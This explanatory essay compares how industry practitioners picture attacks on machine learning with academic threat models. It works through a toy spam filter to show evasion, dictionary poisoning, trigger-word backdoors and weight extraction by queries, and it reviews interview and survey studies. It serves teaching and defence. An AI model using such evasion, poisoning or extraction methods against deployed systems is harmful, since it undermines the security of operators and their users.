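# How industry practitioners understand attacks on machine learning, compared with academic threat models

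## What are the attacks, and what do "threat model" and "mental model" mean?

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program, called a model, gets its behaviour from example data rather than hand-written rules. Companies use models for tasks such as filtering email, detecting fraud and reading medical scans. Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks that work through a model's data, inputs or outputs, and of defences against them. Practitioners, the people who build, run or secure these systems in organisations, often have different ideas from researchers about how someone might attack the systems. Researchers write their ideas down as threat models, while practitioners hold theirs in their heads as mental models.

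A stolen password can also bring down a machine learning system, but protections such as access control, encryption and patching belong to conventional security and do not depend on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. It covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning and leaves attacks on the platform to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

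A toy spam filter can illustrate nearly all of these attacks. In each message, a and b count two kinds of suspicious term, and c counts harmless terms common in office mail. The filter computes the score 3a + 2b − c and blocks the message if the score is 4 or more. Training on messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate sets the weights 3, 2 and −1. A message with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0 scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding one harmless term lowers the score to 4, which the filter still blocks, but adding a second lowers it to 3, and the message passes.

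The toy resembles real filters. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek showed that two common types of filter can both be reduced to a list of weights and a threshold, with negative weights on words that appear more in legitimate mail than in spam. Their filters had just under 290,000 features, while the toy has three.

### The attacks along the pipeline

A model is part of a pipeline, the series of steps from data collection through training to deployment. *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) shows each attack as an arrow from the step the attacker controls to the step where the attack takes effect, which can be far away in the pipeline.

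Evasion happens late in the pipeline. The attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output, as in the example with the two extra harmless terms.

In a poisoning attack, which starts much earlier, the attacker changes training data or labels so that the resulting model behaves badly. To poison the spam filter, attackers need a way to get messages into the data on which the owner retrains it, and a rough idea of the words in the victims' legitimate mail. They don't need to know the weights, and they never change them directly. Suppose they send many junk messages full of harmless terms. Users mark the messages as spam, the owner retrains the filter, and the weight on c rises from −1 to, say, +2. A colleague's note with two harmless terms, which used to score −2, now scores 4 and gets blocked.

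In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, in this way. They added 101 attack messages, each containing a whole dictionary, to a training set of 10,000. The filter then misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The attack messages were only 1% of the training messages, but Nelson and colleagues point out that this figure makes the attack look subtler than it was. At 2% of the mail, the attack messages contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together.

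A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. Suppose an attacker adds some messages containing the nonsense word "qzx" to the training data under the label "legitimate", and the filter learns a weight of −10 for that word. Mail without the word scores much as before, so a test on ordinary mail shows nothing unusual. Spam with the word scores 5 − 10 = −5. The attacker needs more control over the training data than Nelson and colleagues assumed, since their attack mail always entered training with the label "spam". The attacker must also change both the training data and, later, the message. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both.

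Model stealing means copying what a model does by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. If the spam filter returns raw scores, three queries give away all three weights. Suppose the attacker sends messages with (a, b, c) equal to (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and gets back 5, 2 and 1. Writing the unknown weights as $w_a$, $w_b$ and $w_c$, the attacker has

$$w_a + w_b = 5, \qquad w_a + w_c = 2, \qquad w_b + w_c = 1.$$

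Adding the equations gives 8, which is twice the sum of the weights, so the weights sum to 4. Subtracting each equation from this sum gives $w_c = -1$, $w_b = 2$ and $w_a = 3$. The queries have to be independent. For example, a third message of (2, 2, 0) would have returned 10, which the attacker could have worked out from the first answer. The attacker also doesn't know the cut-off of 4, and finds it by watching which scores lead to a block.

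In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed that the same algebra works on commercial services. Their simplest targets had d weights plus a constant, all of which could be recovered with d + 1 independent queries. This took 41 queries on average and at most 113. On Amazon's service, they used 650 queries over 70 seconds to copy a model that recognises handwritten digits, although the "victims" were models they had trained in their own accounts. Some model types took up to 100 times as many queries when the service returned only the chosen category, without a confidence value. More recently, *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) examines how many queries are needed when a service also returns a counterfactual, a changed input that would have received the other decision.

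Someone who steals a model may only want to avoid paying per query. But a stolen spam filter also lets a spammer test messages without the owner noticing, so stealing a model is often a step towards evasion.

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as a patient's file, and uses the model's outputs to work out whether that record was in the training data. One method is to train stand-in models on data the attacker has chosen, see how their outputs differ between records they were trained on and records they were not, and look for the same difference in the target model's outputs. This is the one attack the toy spam filter cannot illustrate well, because its three weights retain almost no trace of any single message. Prompt injection came later, with language models. In this attack, text placed in a model's input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.

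### What a threat model fixes

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, what the attacker can do and what the attacker wants. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, sort the goals by the property under attack. An attack on availability degrades the system until people may stop using it. An attack on integrity leaves overall performance alone and makes particular outputs wrong. Confidentiality covers the secrecy of the model and of its training data, and AML papers often say "privacy" for both. On the spam filter the scheme looks roughly like this:

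| Attack | Must know | Must be able to do | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Roughly what the training mail contains | Get messages into the training data | Availability; in targeted versions, integrity |
| Backdoor | Roughly what the training mail contains | Add labelled training messages, then send mail with the trigger | Integrity |
| White-box evasion | The weights and the cut-off | Edit a message before sending it | Integrity |
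| Black-box evasion | What ordinary mail looks like | Edit messages and, in most versions, see which ones pass | Integrity |
| Model stealing | What counts as a valid input | Send many chosen messages and record the outputs | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | The message in question | Send it and read the output | Confidentiality |

White-box, gray-box and black-box describe how much access an attacker has to a model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, and one with black-box access sees at most its outputs. Gray-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the model's design but not its weights.

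The white-box spammer can calculate how to evade the filter. The message scores 5 and has to get below 4, and each harmless term subtracts 1, so adding two terms gets it through on the first try. The black-box spammer does not know which words are harmless and has to find out by sending test messages within a query budget, which is the number of inputs an attacker can send to the model. Lowd and Meek worked out an efficient way to do this. The attacker first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, which in this example is the one with a single harmless term and a score of 4. The attacker then adds candidate words to that message one at a time, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight.

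In their experiments on Hotmail mail, 30 words found with such test messages were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter. Spammers who could send no test messages had to guess from public word lists. They needed up to 150 words with the best list for each filter, and random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. In this case, a lack of knowledge made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

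Most research nonetheless starts from the white-box attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measure of a defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that survives a white-box attacker will also survive a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. Researchers questioned this starting point early in the field's history. Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the classifier an unrealistic assumption in *Adversarial Learning*, a second paper from 2005.

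Evasion also has a standard formula, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L grows as the model's output gets more wrong. The attacker picks the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible, choosing only from S, the set of allowed changes, which represents the attacker's power. Commonly, S lets each number in the input change by at most some small ε, so no pixel in a picture changes by more than a shade or so. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network, so attackers take repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and return to the nearest point of S whenever they step outside it. The defender tries to choose θ so that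 this maximum loss is small on average.

In the toy example, θ is (3, 2, −1), x is (1, 1, 0), y is "spam", and the loss grows as the score falls. If S lets the attacker add up to two harmless terms, the best δ is (0, 0, 2) and the spam gets through. If S allows only one, the attacker can lower the score only to 4, and the filter still catches the spam. The filter is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on S. That is why *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, treats attack success rates as meaningless without a defined threat model and not directly comparable across threat models. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues argue that if a claim about a defence doesn't specify which attacker the defence should stop, either no experiment can refute the claim or a trivial one can.

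The shape of S matters as well as its size. Suppose the attacker may change each of the three counts by at most 1, which is the usual ε bound with ε = 1. The best attack then deletes both suspicious terms and adds a harmless one. The score drops to −1 and the message gets through, but it no longer contains an advertisement.

Carlini and colleagues concede that size-bounded threat models are highly limited and do not match real threats perfectly. They defend them as a useful exercise because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This seems right if the realistic attacker has at least as much freedom as the imagined one, but it can fail otherwise. For example, a spammer who must keep the sales pitch and has room for only one harmless term cannot evade a filter that the ε = 1 attacker evades easily. Real spammers can add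 far more than one word, so the inference still holds for email. For other systems, somebody has to check what attackers are free to change.

### What a mental model is, and how researchers get at one

The concept of a mental model comes from psychology. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people reason by running small internal models of outside events. In 1983 Philip Johnson-Laird used the idea to explain why people make mistakes on even fairly simple logical puzzles. He argued that solving them correctly requires building several models, which people find hard. The same year Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited a volume on how people understand physical systems such as moving objects and electric circuits. Some people, for instance, picture current in a wire as water in a river and draw wrong conclusions as a result.

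The research that followed never agreed on what a mental model is. In *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, Doyle and Ford (1998) collected definitions from several fields. Some researchers described mental models as deeply ingrained, while others thought people build them for one problem and then discard them. Doyle and Ford define a mental model as a person's inner, conceptual picture of a system in the outside world, and describe it as "relatively enduring and accessible, but limited". Bieringer and colleagues use nearly the same wording.

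In Doyle and Ford's definition of a mental model, "enduring" means that the model stays in long-term memory even as its details change, and "accessible" means that its owner can describe it, at least in part. The model is "limited" because it has to fit into working memory, which holds about seven chunks of information. Doyle and Ford also set a minimum of two variables and two causal links. "More harmless words lower the score" has only one link, so it would be a belief and not yet a model. The structure of a mental model follows the system as its owner perceives it, which may differ from the actual system. Lane (1999) argued in *Friendly amendment* that people can also have mental models of systems that do not exist yet, which matters for practitioners who are still designing their systems.

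An engineer who looks after the toy filter might think of it as a program on a server. In this view, mail comes in, the program scores it, and an attacker who wanted to change the result would have to break in and alter the weights. This mental model is adequate for keeping the server running, and it leads the engineer to guard the password, but it leaves out the fact that the sender chooses c.

Researchers in usable security, the study of how people understand and use security tools, took up mental models because gaps of this kind have practical consequences. They have studied how people picture encryption, security warnings, smart homes and the anonymity network Tor, and have used the results to improve interfaces and the way experts explain risks. The usual method combines a drawing task with a semi-structured interview, in which the researcher covers a fixed list of topics but is free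 to follow up. In a study of machine learning, the researcher might ask someone to sketch the pipeline of a current project and mark where an attacker could get in. Researchers then attach short labels ("codes") to sentences in the transcripts and parts of the sketches, and group the codes into themes. It helps to name specific attacks only late in the interview, because a question about poisoning is quite likely to prompt participants to mention it. Bieringer and colleagues brought this method to AML.

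Doyle and Ford, following the psychologist Donald Norman, describe the finished diagram as the researcher's conceptualisation of someone else's mental model, open to error and bias. People may be unaware of parts of what they think. They may also make up an explanation because someone has asked for one, or give the answer they suppose the interviewer wants. *In Search of a Mental-Model-Like Concept for Group Level Modeling* (Kim, 2007) cites a stronger argument, made by George Richardson and colleagues in 1994, that mental models are not directly accessible at all and that attempts to elicit them distort them. Even if that argument is wrong, silence is weak evidence of ignorance, because a practitioner who never mentions backdoors may have thought of them without saying so.

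### Why the comparison is uneven

A threat model is an explicit assumption about an attacker. A researcher can assume white-box access without believing that any real attacker has it, because the goal may be to find the worst case. A mental model is what a person more or less believes to be true, and others have to infer it from what that person says and draws. Comparing the two therefore means comparing an assumption with an inferred belief, so a difference between them does not by itself show that the practitioner is wrong.

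Suppose two engineers both tell an interviewer that nobody will add words to spam to get it past their filter. One has never heard of evasion, while the other knows about it but also knows that the filter only handles mail between colleagues who have no reason to send spam. Their transcripts may look much the same, and both answers assume a weaker threat than the white-box threat model does. The interviewer can only tell which engineer is mistaken by looking at who can send mail to the filter and what those senders could gain.

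## How do practitioners picture the security of their own systems?

To tell apart the two engineers who dismiss evasion, an interviewer has to find out what each thinks the system consists of and where an outsider could interact with it. Bieringer and colleagues tried to learn this by interviewing 15 industry practitioners and asking each to draw. The researchers believe theirs was the first study of mental models of adversarial machine learning.

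### The interviews

The 15 participants worked at 11 European companies with fewer than 200 employees, in fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and retail. Bieringer and colleagues had also approached two large multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments. So the team searched databases of start-ups, wrote to people on LinkedIn and by email, and offered a €20 voucher. Some participants passed the request on to colleagues, so seven of the 15 came from three companies. Only one of the 15 was a woman, and eight were managers. Of the 14 who filled in a background questionnaire, nine had a PhD.

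The practitioners knew machine learning well, averaging 6.6 correct answers on an eight-question multiple-choice quiz where guessing would have given about 2.7. Fewer than half (6 of 14) had studied security, in a course or on their own. Most had heard of the common attacks, but only one claimed to know any of them well enough to write down the mathematics.

In interviews lasting about 40 minutes, participants described a current project, drew its pipeline on a shared digital whiteboard, and then explained where security problems might arise and what they did about them. The interviewers then showed them short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and asked them to add any relevant attack to the sketch in a different colour. The colours therefore separate what participants volunteered from what they added after prompting. Finally, participants completed a questionnaire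 about which attacks they had already known.

This order reduced priming but did not remove it. Before the interview, participants filled in a background questionnaire that introduced the research as a study of security in machine learning and asked whether they had ever taken a course in AML, so nearly everyone had seen the term before the first interview question. Even so, five of the 15 did not mention AML until the interviewers raised it.

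The codes for the transcripts included "model stealing", "access control" and "doubting attacker". Bieringer and colleagues measured how consistently the coders had worked with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement. The coders' kappa was 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings. If they would have agreed half the time by chance, those values correspond to agreement in roughly 86% and 93% of cases. The coders clearly read the material in much the same way. But they belonged to the team that wrote the codebook. One of its codes was confusion between security and AML, and an outsider might have coded the same sentence differently.

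### Backdoors, keys and cloud servers

Most participants did not keep AML apart from conventional security. They would begin a thought about one and finish it with the other.

P11, a participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study who worked in business intelligence, had just read a description of poisoning that included an example of a backdoor: a model that sorts pictures of cats and dogs, but calls every picture with a smiley in it a cat. This attack requires tampering only with the training data, not with software. P11 nevertheless said that the only way to get a backdoor into the company's models was through Python modules (pieces of ready-made code) that were "somewhat wicked", and in P11's drawing the word "backdoor" points to those modules. P11 seems to have kept the familiar meaning from conventional security, where a backdoor is a hidden way into a program.

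P11's worry was reasonable, because malicious code can alter a model. P11's only mistake was thinking that a model could not be altered in any other way. Grosse and colleagues later concluded that the code libraries used in AI are relevant to its security.

P20, who worked in healthcare, said that an evasion attack would require someone to know how and where the company deployed its model, "and which keys we use". Bieringer and colleagues take these to be cryptographic keys, and say the remark shifts from evasion to conventional security. Whether P20 was right depends on how inputs reach the model, which is unclear from the remark. An attacker who already supplies the input needs no key, just as a spammer needs none to write spam. But if scans reached the model only from a hospital's own machines over an encrypted link, an outsider would have to break in before changing anything.

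P18, from the same company, said that membership inference could happen "only if you break in" and log in to a computer. This claim is harder to defend, because the description P18 had read was about measuring how confident a model is on a given input. Anyone who can use the model and see its confidence can do that.

P12 thought that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure. Bieringer and colleagues say the infrastructure is irrelevant to the attack, which is true when the poisoned data comes in by the same route as the good data. P12 was the only participant who reported completing a lecture course in AML.

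The confusion matters because these attacks need different remedies, even when the loss is the same. Bieringer and colleagues concede that it might not matter in practice whether an attacker got a company's data by tricking an employee, exploiting a software flaw or querying the model. However, a strong password that keeps strangers off the server does not stop a paying customer from stealing the model. P9, who reported no study of either security or AML, recognised this and remarked that somebody could send in 100,000 images, collect the results and try to build a model from them.

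Bieringer and colleagues also checked whether participants used the two sets of ideas interchangeably. If participants did, an AML code and its conventional counterpart should appear in the same interviews. The last column below gives the expected overlap if the two codes were independent, which is the product of their counts divided by 15.

| Conventional code | AML code | Interviews with each | Interviews with both | Expected by chance |
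|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code breach | Model stealing | 7 and 6 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Data breach | Membership inference | 11 and 3 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Conventional attack on availability | AML attack on availability | 4 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Code breach and model stealing were the only conventional and machine learning threats that participants tended to mention together. Everyone who talked about model stealing also talked about a code breach, and some never said how the theft would happen. P6, for instance, was worried about the models and the training data and said only that it would be bad if people stole them. Participants mentioned membership inference and data breaches together about as often as chance would predict. Evasion and poisoning have no close conventional counterpart. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that participants blurred conventional security and machine learning security without treating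 them as the same thing.

The counts support the second half of that conclusion better than the first, because a participant who fully understood both fields would also mention code breaches and model stealing in one interview. The evidence for confusion comes from only a handful of quotations.

### Two standards for threats and defences

Participants also treated the two kinds of threat differently, assuming that conventional attacks were a danger but not that attacks on machine learning were. P9 worried about the server's passwords, without needing evidence of past incidents, because "anybody can reverse-engineer or sniff it or something". On poisoning, P9 said that users could upload images to a community feature and might try to get around something, but was not really concerned because the company had not seen much of it yet.

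Four of the 15 participants placed responsibility for AML threats elsewhere, for example with a client or another team. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability, and nine believed that something they already had in place would work as a defence. Yet once the interviewers had brought up AML, six said they felt insecure about it. Three of those six had not mentioned it before, and two had called it a low priority. Some of the low concern in this group was therefore closer to not having thought about the matter than to a settled judgement, and some participants said after the interview that it had made them more aware. Experience gave at least one participant reason for concern, since P10, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud.

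The difference also applies to defences. All 13 participants who mentioned a defence named a conventional one, such as encryption or passwords. Eight mentioned something that makes an AML attack harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. For example, five had people checking data or outputs, but only two of them knew that this also hinders an attacker. Three used models whose decisions they could explain, but only one did so for security.

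Bieringer and colleagues define an AML defence broadly, as anything that makes things harder for an attacker. Their list includes retraining, and P14 described a version of it. When the model was unsure about certain data, the company sent those cases back into the data set to train a second version. But retraining is also how the attacker poisoned the toy spam filter in the previous section. Whether P14's routine helps or hurts security depends on who can produce uncertain cases and who checks their labels. A company that retrains only to improve accuracy has no particular reason to look into either.

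P15, a participant who worked in computational linguistics, said the product could make little use of machine-generated language because of how people might abuse it. This restriction served as a defence, but P15 also called the machine learning pipeline the less critical security problem.

### Later evidence on the confusion

The best independent check comes from Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. They recruited 21 data scientists and data engineers on Upwork, a freelancing platform, and paid them $89 each for a 90-minute interview. Their advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so it was less likely to attract people interested in those topics.

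Some practitioners misunderstood how their own systems could be attacked. An engineer whose company offered its models to clients over the internet believed that an attacker would need to get deep into the company's back end to feed the models adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion), but the access that clients already had would have been enough. A manager who made predictions for a bank thought that the security team would be the first line of defence against adversarial machine learning attacks. Mink and colleagues point out that this team cannot stop a dishonest client from extracting training data through ordinary queries.

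Other participants in the same study, by contrast, saw no connection between machine learning and security, and one called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Someone who believes this does nothing about attacks, and neither does someone who thinks that every attack is a break-in and leaves them to the security team.

Mink and colleagues did not count how many people held each view, because they wanted to find obstacles rather than measure how common they were. They noticed that misconceptions arose as soon as they explained AML to participants, and went away only after a detailed discussion. They had adapted their explanation from the one Bieringer and colleagues used, so the wording may have contributed to the confusion in both studies, though it cannot account for all of it.

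A larger survey gives more mixed evidence. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, whom they recruited through their own contacts and by messaging members of online communities. The team overlaps with the interview study's, so the survey is not an independent check. Before naming any attack, the researchers asked an open question about security challenges. The answers included 35 mentions of conventional security, such as access control, and 21 of AML. The largest group, with 52 mentions, concerned data and was often so vague ("data security") that it could have meant either.

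Grosse and colleagues find it notable that so many people answered a question about AML with conventional threats. But the question was about the most pressing security challenges in participants' daily work, and someone who knows both fields may well put access control first. One respondent chose conventional threats deliberately, explaining that they still seemed the most prevalent.

Forty-nine people explained why they thought evasion was irrelevant. Five of them cited the quality or safety of their training data, which evasion does not target, and another relied on access controls, monitoring and encryption. Six of those who did find evasion relevant thought it was not a security issue, which blurs the distinction between an attack and an accident. One of these six suggested that evasion might be a case of overfitting, where a model has learned its training data too closely.

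More recent work mostly repeats the finding without testing it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites it and warns that people who do not separate the two fields may overestimate established protections. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also quotes it. Its survey of 12 professionals, recruited at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni platform, measured how concerned they were about AML, not whether they could tell it apart from other threats.

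*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which reports interviews with 15 people about data, ethics and compliance, offers faint evidence of change. Only three said existing security measures could serve at least some part of their AI, and two of those three had non-technical jobs. Others mentioned new classes of threats and said security could not keep up with the technology. These interviews covered different topics, so they cannot show that the old confusion has gone. Bieringer and colleagues expected their own results to be valid only for a time.

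### A workflow instead of a model

The standard formula for evasion has one model, θ, and one input, x. When Bieringer and colleagues asked people in companies to draw the systems they worked on, the model was often a small part of the drawing, and sometimes the drawing had several models.

Participants drew pipelines partly because the interviewers asked what kind of pipeline they used, but they chose what to include. Twelve of the 15 included components that the researchers had not expected, such as the equipment that captures the data, a particular database or the hardware on which the model would run. P6 described a pipeline that forks in several directions, and drew arrows within and between models. Six participants left the model out of their drawings.

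P1, who worked in human resources software, drew one of the most detailed sketches, which included a database and an interface through which users could reach the models. P1 used three consecutive red arrows between components to show what P1 called a data injection attack, with a note where the attack began. P1 traced a similar path for every attack the interviewers presented. Bieringer and colleagues had not expected anyone to do this, which is close to how they depict attacks themselves.

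P10's drawing was much sparser. It had a box labelled "detection", and P10 coloured the places where data went in and results came out to show that an attack was possible there. The drawing didn't show how an attack would proceed. In conversation, though, P10 gave a fair account of poisoning, explaining that the company had to assume its data might contain any number of modified samples, without knowing which ones.

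The amount of detail in a drawing also did not reliably indicate how concerned the practitioner was. P1 mapped the attacks carefully but did not consider evasion a high priority and thought other teams were responsible for machine learning security. P10, by contrast, was among the most alert of the 15 practitioners.

Probably not all practitioners see the whole workflow. Many of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew only their own part of it. Some data scientists could not say how others had gathered or processed their data, and a data engineer did not know much about what the models would need. One participant simply took the client's data and trained on it. The difference from Bieringer and colleagues' findings may be due to the samples. More than half of Bieringer and colleagues' participants were managers, and all worked in small firms, where one person can more easily follow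 the data from start to finish. Employees of the two multinationals that declined to take part might have had a narrower view.

### Is the wider view a mistake?

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to side with practitioners who talk about databases and servers, even though, by the standards of most AML research, they miss the point that the model itself can be fooled. The team, mostly Microsoft researchers, attacked their own organisation's deployed machine learning systems, which had millions of users. They had full access, like a white-box attacker.

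With that knowledge, they found that the weaknesses often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate would not have removed these weaknesses. They also explain that if one model lets through an input it should have rejected, the models after it have to work on data unlike anything they were built for. A malicious input can then compromise the whole system. Even an unusual one can make the later models behave erratically, which gives an attacker clues about how the system works.

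A small extension of the toy spam filter shows how this can happen. Suppose a company adds a second model that recognises the language of each message and sends the message to a spam filter for that language. If the language is unclear, a programmer has the system deliver the message anyway, so that no customer loses real mail. A spammer can now get through every time by mixing three languages in one message. Because the message never reaches a spam filter, somebody who studied the filter's weights with white-box access would find nothing wrong. Drawing the workflow might reveal the problem, since the drawing would include an arrow that bypasses the filter.

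Considering the whole system also reveals more places to put a defence. Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even though they knew every component, so they suggest that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds with a probability of $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. Locking the attacker out after five failures reduces this to $1 - 0.98^{5}$, or about 10%, even though the model is as easy to fool as before. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can open new accounts.

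*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for changing the larger system and its processes. It criticises earlier work for neglecting this option and the manager's decision about whether to accept a risk.

The evidence from Evtimov and colleagues is limited because it comes from one organisation and they write "often" without giving a count. They do not say that the weakness of individual models is harmless. Their argument rests on an old idea from systems security, that engineers can build a secure system with some insecure parts, but only if they know which parts are insecure. They consider the model one of those parts.

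Many of Bieringer and colleagues' participants considered the security of the wider system but overlooked that of the model. For example, P18 drew every step of the workflow in order, with arrows between them, but marked no threats. P18 said that the countermeasures were all in the interface through which others reached the system, and that "we do not really protect the machine learning part".

P7's work in video surveillance shows a strength and a limit of the wider view. The company had set up its network so that data could leave the customer's site but nothing from the internet could connect to the server there. This keeps out network intruders, but anyone who walks past the camera can still affect the model's input through their appearance.

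P7 had also considered that person, and reasoned that if someone went to one station for a day and fed the system wrong data, this would be only 1/365 of a year's training data and would make no difference to the neural network. This is a sensible argument based on the workflow, and it may well hold against an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general. Even then, the share of wrong data doesn't fully predict the harm, as Nelson and colleagues' dictionary messages showed. The argument is even weaker against a backdoor, because the attacker only needs the model to learn one rare trigger. A day of footage in which the trigger appears repeatedly might be enough, even if the other 364 days are clean.

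## Which attacks do practitioners fear, and how do they explain dismissing the others?

P7 saw little danger in poisoning, but organisations most often named it as the attack that would affect them most in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each, they spoke to the developer who built the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. They do not explain how they found the organisations, except that they looked for fairly mature investments in machine learning. The sample had no start-ups, came mostly from the United States and Europe, and leaned towards fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government.

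### The most damaging attack

The interviewers went through a list of 11 attacks and let each organisation choose one.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's outputs) | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Adversarial examples (evasion) | 2 |
| Five other attacks | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, but there were only 28 organisations, and the error remains in the final version of the paper. The breakdown of organisations by sector also adds up to 29, so Kumar and colleagues may have counted one organisation twice. Removing one vote would not change the top two places.

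Evasion, which has the standard formula and is the subject of much of the research, got two votes. Adversarial examples in the physical domain, such as an altered road sign, got none. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this was because the organisations had no cars or drones. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) similarly describes the group of attacks that includes evasion as "heavily cited in academia", but says their relevance varies by business, from high for autonomous vehicles to low for ordinary business analytics.

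The question also favoured poisoning, because Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect the organisation most without asking how likely it was. A poisoned model can go wrong for every customer until somebody retrains it, while an evasion attack usually changes the output for the attacker's own input. An organisation could therefore choose poisoning without expecting it to happen. The 2025 taxonomy describes poisoning as a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk.

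Another explanation, from Kumar and colleagues, is that people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within a day it was posting abuse because users had fed it abuse. A financial technology company that used models to suggest products to customers told the interviewers that it worried about inappropriate recommendations "like attack on Tay".

Each organisation could vote for only one attack, so the result also depends on how finely the list divides the attacks. Poisoning and backdoors both work through the training data, and together they got 14 votes. Model stealing, model inversion and membership inference all threaten confidentiality, and together they got 13. Kumar and colleagues write that organisations care most about attacks that could breach privacy, but this fits the votes only if model stealing counts as such an attack, because model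 inversion and membership inference got only seven votes between them. Evasion stays near the bottom however the attacks are grouped, though the votes don't show whether any organisation considered it the second most damaging attack.

### Trust in libraries and cloud providers

Nearly all the organisations relied on other companies' technology. Sixteen built their models with free machine learning libraries such as TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. Ten rented machine learning as a service from a cloud provider, and only two built their systems from scratch.

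Many of the security analysts believed that the algorithms in popular libraries were already secure against adversarial manipulation and had been through real attacks. Kumar and colleagues think this belief came from experience with conventional software, where people assume that a company like Google or Facebook has stress-tested its code before releasing it.

That is a reasonable assumption about bugs in the code but not about the model, because the library supplies the training procedure and the weights come from the data. Even with a flawless library, the toy spam filter would learn that harmless office terms indicate legitimate mail, so adding two of them would still get the spam through. When Kumar and colleagues wrote, TensorFlow was the only framework with consolidated security guidance, which covered conventional attacks and linked to separate tools for testing against adversarial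 ones.

Organisations that rented models often expected the provider to make the models robust. They had a better case, because a customer who cannot see or change a model can hardly repair it. But the customer still decides who can send inputs to the product and what the product does with the outputs. If a shop connects a rented image model to a page where anyone can upload pictures, the shop has created an opportunity for evasion, however good the provider is.

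None of the organisations voted for attacks through software dependencies or the machine learning supply chain. This fits their trust in suppliers, but it is weak evidence because each organisation could vote for only one attack. P11, who worried about "wicked" Python modules, was more suspicious.

All 28 organisations called the security of AI important to their business, but only five reported a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning (AML), and six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said that AML "looks futuristic". Kumar and colleagues put the number of organisations without the right tools at 25 of 28 (89%) in the introduction and 22 of 25 (88%) in the findings. The second figure is probably correct, because it matches a table in which three organisations said that they secured their machine learning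 systems, 22 said that they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer.

### What 139 practitioners gave as reasons

Kumar and colleagues recorded the votes but few of the reasons for them. Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners for their reasons in an anonymous, unpaid survey with 32 questions. Respondents read a two-sentence description of each attack, rated its relevance to their own work from "irrelevant" to "very relevant", and explained the rating in their own words.

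About a quarter of the respondents were machine learning engineers, about a fifth were researchers, and about a fifth were data scientists. Their organisations were in at least 26 countries. Grosse and colleagues estimate that 35 respondents were academics without industry experience. The sample probably also missed some of the least concerned practitioners, since nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to fill it in because they felt that they knew too little or that the topic did not apply to them.

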